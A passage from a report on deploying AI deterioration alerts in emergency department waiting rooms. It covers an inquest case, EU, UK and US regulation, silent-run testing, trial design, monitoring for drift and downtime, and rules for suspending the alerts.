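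Marks also raised a concern about future patients. Some staff in Hull used the Manchester triage system and others used a different one, which the court's independent expert called unacceptable. The department was still using both at the time of the inquest, and there didn't seem to be enough money to train everyone in the Manchester system. Marks suggested that the trust fund a rapid switch to it and gave the trust until 3 July 2026 to reply.

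An inquest doesn't decide civil liability, and this one linked the death to the delay, not to the two triage systems. The case still shows that many people can share responsibility. Staff in Goole recognised sepsis but left treatment to Hull. Staff in Hull cleared the department, and managers ran it with two sets of triage rules. An alert in the waiting room would probably not have helped Pretorius, because he was no longer there.

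Adding software to a department like this would make responsibility harder to trace. Suppose the software reminds nurses to recheck patients at intervals set by triage category. It could then schedule different recheck times for two equally ill patients because their nurses used different scales. If one of them died, the nurse could say she had followed her scale, and the manufacturer could say the hospital had entered inconsistent categories. A hospital should therefore settle on one triage scale before it buys alerts that depend on it.

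### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. A system can qualify if its use is listed in *Annex III*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Point 5(d) covers AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The wording of that last phrase is unclear, but the European Commission's *Essential Services* clarifies it with examples, including AI that prioritises patients in EDs without performing clinical assessment or diagnosis.

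A system stays in this class even if a person reviews its output. The European Commission also includes software that listens to emergency calls waiting in a queue and alerts a call-taker to those that seem life-threatening, even though the call-taker decides what to do. An alert about someone in a waiting room serves much the same purpose. A simple NEWS2 calculator probably falls outside the Act, because people wrote all its rules and it infers nothing from data.

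The other route applies to products that already need an independent safety assessment under EU product law, including many medical devices. Software that predicts deterioration from vital signs will often be one of these products. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, described in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, emergency triage systems may also fall into this group.

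The deadline depends on the route. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, and the National Law Review confirms that medical devices are in the later group. For a waiting room, the dates are roughly as follows.

| Software | Route | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
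| AI that orders the queue without clinical assessment | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a medical device and needs independent assessment | Product law | 2 August 2028 |
| A package that contains both | Possibly both | Unclear; 2 December 2027 is the safer assumption |

The last row matters because vendors often sell check-in, triage and alerts together. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reports that under the draft guidelines, one module with a use listed in Annex III can make the whole system high-risk. So a vendor that calls its product a medical device can't be sure that the later date covers the whole package. Cuatrecasas also describes a grace period for systems already on the market, so a hospital needs to ask whether its version qualifies.

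The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that check compliance. It also lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection. A separate European Commission *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change the AI Act's list of product laws as part of a reform of medical-device rules, so how the Act applies to devices could change again. In the meantime, manufacturers must meet the existing medical-device rules.

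Once the duties apply, Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 covers the hospital, which the Act calls a deployer. The hospital must:

- follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
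- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the manufacturer if it may present a serious risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

Agent Liability EU's unofficial *EU AI Act Annex III high-risk AI categories sector guide* also lists requirements for registration in an EU database and, in some cases, an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights. Both mainly concern public hospitals and others that provide public services.

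The duty to give overseers authority and support partly answers the objection about blame. A hospital that named a nurse as overseer but gave her no time to read alerts would struggle to show that it had complied. But a breach of the Act doesn't automatically entitle a patient to compensation. The Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, so negligence claims still depend on national law. Six months is also a short time to keep a log; in England, for comparison, an injured adult normally has three years to sue.

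The European Union's 2026 amendments also replaced hospitals' duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a softer duty to support their learning. They also let deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. A hospital could rely on this to compare missed alerts between ethnic groups.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, software is generally a medical device under regulations from 2002 if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, monitor or treat disease. The manufacturer must register the software with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and report serious incidents. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules.

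English hospitals also work with two NHS safety standards, which cover health IT whether or not it is a medical device. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, which must assess clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use the software. The current versions, DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, date from 2018.

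For the woman in the waiting room, the manufacturer would have to consider what happens if the software fails to send an alert, and the hospital would have to consider what happens if the alert arrives when the only nurse is busy. If the hospital listed that danger before launch but did nothing about it, its safety file would be strong evidence against the hospital, and if it never considered the danger, the patient's lawyers would ask why not.

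NHS England says that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of these standards, which means considering them seriously and having a good reason for any departure. This is a weaker duty than NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* suggests when it calls compliance mandatory. Parliament has since created stronger powers. A duty to comply with information standards came into force in July 2025, and since February 2026 such a duty can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions of the two standards to use these powers.

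The standards also predate most hospital AI. In 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers found gaps in how the standards cover AI, interactions between complex systems and monitoring after launch. They wanted the standards to stay compulsory, with clearer consequences for organisations that ignore them. According to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*, a consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026. Until new versions appear, a hospital can meet every requirement without having a plan for a model whose accuracy declines.

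An English case partly answers whether a hospital is responsible when a kiosk misleads patients about waiting times. In 2010 an ED receptionist in south London told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He left and suffered permanent brain damage. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that the hospital had a duty not to give patients misleading information about waiting times, even through non-clinical staff. A hospital would find it hard to argue that this duty does not apply when a kiosk gives the same information.

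### The United States

American law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, but most alerts about deteriorating patients don't qualify. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, issued its current guidance in January 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but it sets out which software the agency intends to regulate. To escape device status, software must pass all four of these tests:

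1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms or a single test result.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't mainly rely on the software.

Urgent alerts fail the fourth test because, the FDA reasons, a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation. A vendor therefore can't avoid regulation just by adding an explanation to an urgent alert. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) report the FDA's view that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. They count failing to act because the software gave no prompt as automation bias,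 so the concern also applies to the version of the case in which the software gives no alert.

Faruq and Deoras explain that in 2026 the FDA removed urgency from the third test in its guidance but kept it in the fourth. This makes little difference to waiting-room alerts, since failing one test is enough. The FDA's examples cover most types of alert a hospital might buy.

| Software | FDA's position |
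|---|---|
| Alert for sepsis or stroke based on the patient's record | Device |
| Alert for a possible heart attack based on ECG reports and blood results | Device |
| Alert for deterioration based on hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Device |
| Prediction of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours | Device |
| Reminder of a clinician's order | Not a device if it passes all four tests |

Measuring vital signs less often doesn't help much. Faruq and Deoras say that routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally don't count as a pattern, so software that uses them may pass the first test. It will still fail the fourth if a nurse is meant to act on its output at once. A timer that only shows when observations are overdue has a better chance of staying outside the rules, because it doesn't assess the patient's illness. The FDA says software that gives recommendations directly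 to patients is a device, which could affect kiosks that advise people where to seek care.

The FDA's approach supports part of the objection about nominal reviewers, because the agency doesn't accept a hurried clinician as a substitute for checking the software. But device status doesn't mean the FDA has authorised a product, and authorisation wouldn't settle a negligence claim. A hospital also needs to read the approved use. If the manufacturer tested and labelled an alert for ward patients with hourly observations, a hospital that used it in a waiting room with checks every four hours would have to explain that decision.

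## Testing the system before use and monitoring it afterwards

An alert that works on a ward may not work in a waiting room. A hospital can check by running the software without showing anyone the results and then rehearsing the response with simulated alerts. If both tests go well, it can turn on the alerts one department at a time and keep measuring for as long as it uses them.

In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) found live or prospective testing in only 8 of 20 ED studies. Most of the studies had no plan for updating the model.

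### The silent run

In a silent run, the software scores real patients as they arrive, but staff don't see the scores. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in earlier testing to 0.50 in the silent run, no better than chance. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further sets of silent-run patients.

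The drop in performance is usually smaller. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a silent test of software that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment. Over three months in 2025, the software did somewhat worse than it had on past records because staff wrote their notes differently and the mix of patients had changed.

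How long a silent run needs to be depends on how many patients deteriorate. If four deteriorate each day, a four-week run will include 112 of them, and an estimated sensitivity of 75% would have a margin of error of 8 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 290 such patients, or ten weeks. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model silently for six months and calculated its accuracy each month. An ED that does the same can see whether accuracy changes as winter begins.

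The hospital should also count alerts by time since the patient's arrival. In the Boston-area sepsis data, Tuttle and colleagues found that 13.6% of scores in the first two hours passed the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. If a waiting room follows the same pattern, many alerts will concern patients the triage nurse has just seen, and the hospital may want to withhold those alerts.

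It is harder to find out which patients really got worse. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported measures such as AUC, and far fewer checked the software's output against what clinicians found. In a waiting room, a patient whose blood pressure fell and recovered between two checks will be wrongly counted as stable. Nurses can reduce this error by taking hourly observations on a random sample of waiting patients, whatever their scores.

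There are no formal guidelines for silent runs. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), one of the review's authors says she would like hospitals to be required to do one before adopting an AI tool. A hospital also has to decide in advance what staff will do if they check the results and see that a patient is in danger. The simplest rule is to read the scores only after the patient has left. If staff read them live, they must be free to intervene and should record each time they do.

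### Rehearsing the response

A simulation can test whether staff will come to the patient after an alert, which a silent run can't. *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* recommends simulations and tabletop drills before public health agencies rely on AI, and an ED can use the same method. For example, a volunteer sits in the waiting room under a test record, the software sends an alert with a NEWS2 score of 6, and an observer times each step against the written procedure.

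Drills are most useful at night, during shift changes and when one person holds two roles. Staff should know that drills will happen but not when. Ten successful drills are weak evidence, because the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in four. Thirty without a failure would lower that limit to about one in ten. The observer must be able to cancel a drill if it would take a nurse away from a sick patient. The observer should log each cancellation, because a real alert at that time would probably have gone unanswered.

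### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Hospitals can compare deaths before and after the alerts go live, but the season or other changes there could account for the result, as in the studies of TriageGO and COMPOSER. A new waiting-room nurse, for example, may find many of the patients the software would have flagged.

Changes in how often staff record observations are easier to miss. Suppose 150 patients a month reach a NEWS2 score of 5 while waiting, and 11 of them die. Before the launch, staff measure often enough to find 100 of these patients, including 10 who die, so the recorded death rate is 10%. Afterwards, prompts lead staff to find all 150, and the recorded rate falls to 7.3%, although 11 patients still die each month.

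Comparisons over long periods are especially vulnerable to other changes in the hospital. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* compares a Spanish hospital's results before the model's launch, from January 2011 to March 2019, with those after it, from April 2019 to June 2024. The researchers excluded 32 months because of the pandemic. Of the 31 remaining months after the launch, 20 were more than three years after it, when much else in the hospital had probably changed.

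*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* points out that most studies of early-warning scores report associations or before-and-after comparisons. In *From AUC to Action*, Kshatri (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies, which found that ED sepsis alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. However, combining studies doesn't remove any bias they share.

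### Starting at random dates

A stepped-wedge trial lets every department have the alerts eventually but chooses the order at random. Here is a schedule for four departments.

| Department | Oct–Nov | Dec–Jan | Feb–Mar | Apr–May | Jun–Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Silent | Alerts | Alerts | Alerts | Alerts |
| B | Silent | Silent | Alerts | Alerts | Alerts |
| C | Silent | Silent | Silent | Alerts | Alerts |
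| D | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Alerts |

Suppose that between the first two periods, deaths among flagged patients rise from 2.0% to 2.2% in department A, which has introduced alerts, and from 2.0% to 2.5% in the others, which have not. The alerts may have prevented three deaths per 1,000 flagged patients, because deaths rose by 0.3 percentage points less in A than in the other departments over the same winter. A before-and-after comparison in A alone would suggest that alerts do harm. A statistical model compares the departments in this way across all the periods. The silent scores identify comparable patients before each launch.

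Randomizing the order in which departments start using the system matters because the most eager department would otherwise go first, and it might have been improving anyway. In the Saudi sepsis trial, a coordinator outside the research team kept the order secret and revealed which group of wards was next only a month before its launch, according to the *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*.

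Randomising individual patients would be statistically simpler but may be unsafe. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* tested stroke alerts at four Houston-area centres. The researchers rejected patient-level randomisation partly because doctors treating a stroke would not have known whether to expect an alert. A nurse watching a waiting room would have the same problem.

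One weakness of this design is that alerts are always more common in the later periods, so the result depends on adjusting correctly for time. This was a problem in the Saudi trial, whose launches coincided with the pandemic. When a trial has few sites, an unusual year at one hospital can also distort the result. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes VITAL-MD, a Korean trial with only four hospitals. The trial leaves a seven-day gap around each launch while staff adjust. The researchers, some of whom work for the software's maker, expect the main results in 2027.

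A stepped-wedge trial in Australian EDs, *Emergency nurse Protocols Initiating Care—Sydney Triage to Admission Risk Tool*, is more directly relevant to patients in the waiting room. It tests a package that combines a deterioration tool, a prediction of admission and 73 protocols that let nurses start treatment. A good result would support the package as a whole, but it wouldn't show how much the deterioration tool contributed.

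### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose 2.0% of patients who trigger an alert die without a response, and a hospital hopes to reduce this to 1.6%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. These choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula, which gives the number of patients needed in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.016 × 0.984) / (0.020 − 0.016)² ≈ 17,300

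A department with 12 alerts a day would need almost eight years to collect both groups. Detecting a difference half as large would require roughly four times as many patients.

The formula also assumes that patients are independent, but patients at one site share its staff and habits. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures how alike they are. In a simple trial that assigns whole sites to one group or the other, the required number of patients is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per site. With 350 patients per site, an ICC of 0.001 raises the required number from 17,300 to about 23,000, and an ICC of 0.01 raises it to about 78,000.

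Stepped-wedge trials need a more complex sample-size calculation, but clustering can still greatly increase the number of patients needed. VITAL-MD is designed to detect a 40% reduction in cardiac arrests among high-risk patients, from 6.7% to 4.0%. That would take about 2,200 patients without clustering, but the researchers planned for 7,002. The trial could easily miss a smaller reduction that would still be worthwhile.

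A single hospital can learn more from measures more directly tied to the alert, such as the share of patients reviewed within 30 minutes of their first abnormal reading. Detecting a rise in that share from 50% to 60% would require about 385 patients in each group, or about nine weeks at 12 alerts a day. Each of these measures can mislead in a different way.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
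|---|---|---|
| Time from first abnormal sign to review | From the first reading that would trigger an alert to new observations at the chair | Checking more often finds the sign earlier, which can lengthen the interval |
| Reviews completed on time | Share of alerts followed by new observations within ten minutes | A nurse may take observations and do nothing about them |
| Patients found collapsed while waiting | Every collapse, including those after which the patient recovers | Collapses are rare, and better reporting increases the count |
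| Waits of patients with no alert | Median and longest waits at each acuity level | Waits also change with demand |

Kshatri asks departments to check that sepsis alerts don't increase overtreatment or inequity. Collapses are the most serious events to monitor, but one hospital can't learn much from a single year's count. A department that averages six a year will have three or fewer in about one year in seven by chance.

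### Why a working alert looks inaccurate

When staff rescue a patient after an alert, the record shows an alert and no deterioration, so the alert looks like a false alarm. Suppose the software sends alerts on 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If staff rescue 20 of those 30, then 90 alerts will look like false alarms, although only 70 were.

| | If nobody responded | In the hospital's records |
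|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by deterioration | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Deteriorations without an alert | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 50% |

A manager who saw only the records might switch off software that was saving 20 patients from deterioration. If nurses grew tired of the alerts and stopped responding, the recorded accuracy would rise back to 30%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* similarly warns that a model can stay accurate after launch while doing harm. For example, if staff gave up early on patients with a high predicted risk of death, more of them would die and the predictions would look right.

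Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used a simulation to estimate the size of this error. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and positive predictive value by about 65%, although the model had not changed.

Withholding alerts for a few randomly chosen patients would show the software's true accuracy, but this is hard to justify once staff rely on the alerts. A hospital can track patient outcomes instead, but if they don't improve, the cause may be poor predictions, staff who ignore the alerts or treatment that doesn't help.

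Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many deteriorations the extra treatment prevented and adding them to the recorded number. In the example, suppose staff treated 40 more patients than they would have without alerts, and treatment cut those patients' average risk from 75% to 25%. That would prevent 20 deteriorations, which added to the 10 on record gives the true figure of 30 in 100. The method depends on a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect. It also can't yet handle more than one prediction per patient or visit, so it doesn't suit a score that software recalculates throughout a wait.

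For now, a department can ask clinicians to review a sample of alerts each month and judge from the bedside observations whether each patient needed urgent care. Treatment alone doesn't prove that they did, since the alert may have prompted it. The department can also track how many patients without an alert deteriorate. Preventing deterioration in flagged patients doesn't affect that number if alerts change only those patients' care, but in a waiting room alerts may also make everyone else wait longer.

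### When the data or the software change

Accuracy can also actually fall, which is called drift. The mix of patients may change, as in an influenza outbreak, or a new records system may store temperature in a different field, so that the software treats it as missing. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model with 48 inputs that Clalit Health Services in Israel used to predict hospital admission. Monitoring detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test, which could have distorted the predictions if the model had relied more heavily on that test.

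Monitoring a system's inputs can reveal a problem before outcomes are known, but the alarm threshold must be chosen carefully. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests an alarm when the population stability index, a measure of how far a distribution has moved, exceeds 0.25. If 30% of a department's patients were over 65 at launch, that share would have to reach about 55% to trigger the alarm. At 40%, the index would be only 0.04, although the number of alerts might already have changed a lot. A department could instead set a separate limit for each important input and check every day how many patients have each vital sign on record.

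Outcomes still need monitoring, because the link between vital signs and deterioration can change while the inputs look normal. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) proposes keeping a running total of the differences between predicted and actual outcomes, so that a small, steady error eventually passes a limit. Ansari and colleagues note that in simulations this method becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more.

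Suppliers can also change the software without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the version described in compliance documents may not be the one in use. A hospital can require notice of changes in its contract, log the version with every score, and run the new version in the background alongside the old one before switching. The same precautions apply to retraining. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* replayed past visits to compare ten schedules, from weekly retraining to none. A hospital could run a similar comparison on its own records.

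Downtime is dangerous because staff can mistake it for a quiet shift. At an average of 12 alerts a day, about 14% of four-hour periods would have no alerts by chance, so staff may not suspect a fault until most of a shift has passed. An hourly test message to the nurse's phone would reveal the fault much sooner. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends a documented fallback for such failures. In a waiting room, this can be a paper list of patients with their last NEWS2 scores and the times of their next observations. When the system returns, staff should enter the missing observations before they rely on its scores.

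### Deaths without an alert

If a hospital reviews only its alerts, it will not find the patients the software missed. In the Houston data from Ostermayer and colleagues, more than half of the visits with sepsis had no alert. A department should therefore review every death and collapse among people who waited, including those who left and died at home, if it can trace them.

The review should establish why no alert reached anyone. If the last observations were old, the department needs more frequent checks. If the score was just below the threshold or an earlier alert had muted the next one, the settings may need to change. If the alert was sent but not delivered, the fault is technical. Some patients will have had normal readings throughout. In those cases, the reviewers should ask whether anyone had noticed pain or a worrying appearance and had a way to report it.

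The hospital should compare these cases, and the time from alert to review, by age, sex, ethnicity and need for an interpreter. Even if the system is equally sensitive for every group, it helps a group less when staff take longer to respond to that group's alerts. Small numbers can mislead here too. If a group has six deteriorating patients a month, one more missed patient lowers the system's sensitivity for that group by 17 percentage points, so an automatic alarm at a 10-point gap would often go off by chance. Reviewing individual cases each month and comparing rates once a year is more practical.

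### When to switch it off

Hospitals often have no firm plan for monitoring AI systems. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, staff at American health systems described mostly improvised monitoring, and one said that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything. VITAL-MD has no criteria for stopping the software, because the researchers consider the risk minimal. Leaving out such criteria is harder to defend in a waiting room, where each alert can take a nurse away from other patients.

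*Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* advises public health agencies to decide in advance what would trigger retraining or suspension. An ED might use rules like these, with limits adjusted to local results.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Alerts name the wrong patient, or the version changes without notice | Hide all alerts immediately |
| Two hourly test messages in a row fail to arrive | Declare downtime and start the paper list |
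| Staff complete fewer than 80% of reviews on time for two weeks | Add staff or reduce alerts, and hide them if the next two weeks are no better |
| Patients without alerts wait longer than in departments still running silently | Stop alerts from changing the order of the queue |
| Reviews are no faster after six months | Withdraw the system |

A fall in recorded accuracy should lead to a review of cases rather than an automatic shutdown, because alerts could be counted as wrong when treatment prevented the harm they predicted. The nurse in charge needs authority to hide the alerts at any hour. A named manager should decide whether to restore them and should make any report the law requires.

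If the department hides the alerts but lets the software keep scoring patients, it preserves the data needed to find the fault, but staff lose a warning they may have come to depend on. Nurses who have worked with alerts for two years may check the waiting room less often, so the department should schedule extra observations from the hour the alerts stop.
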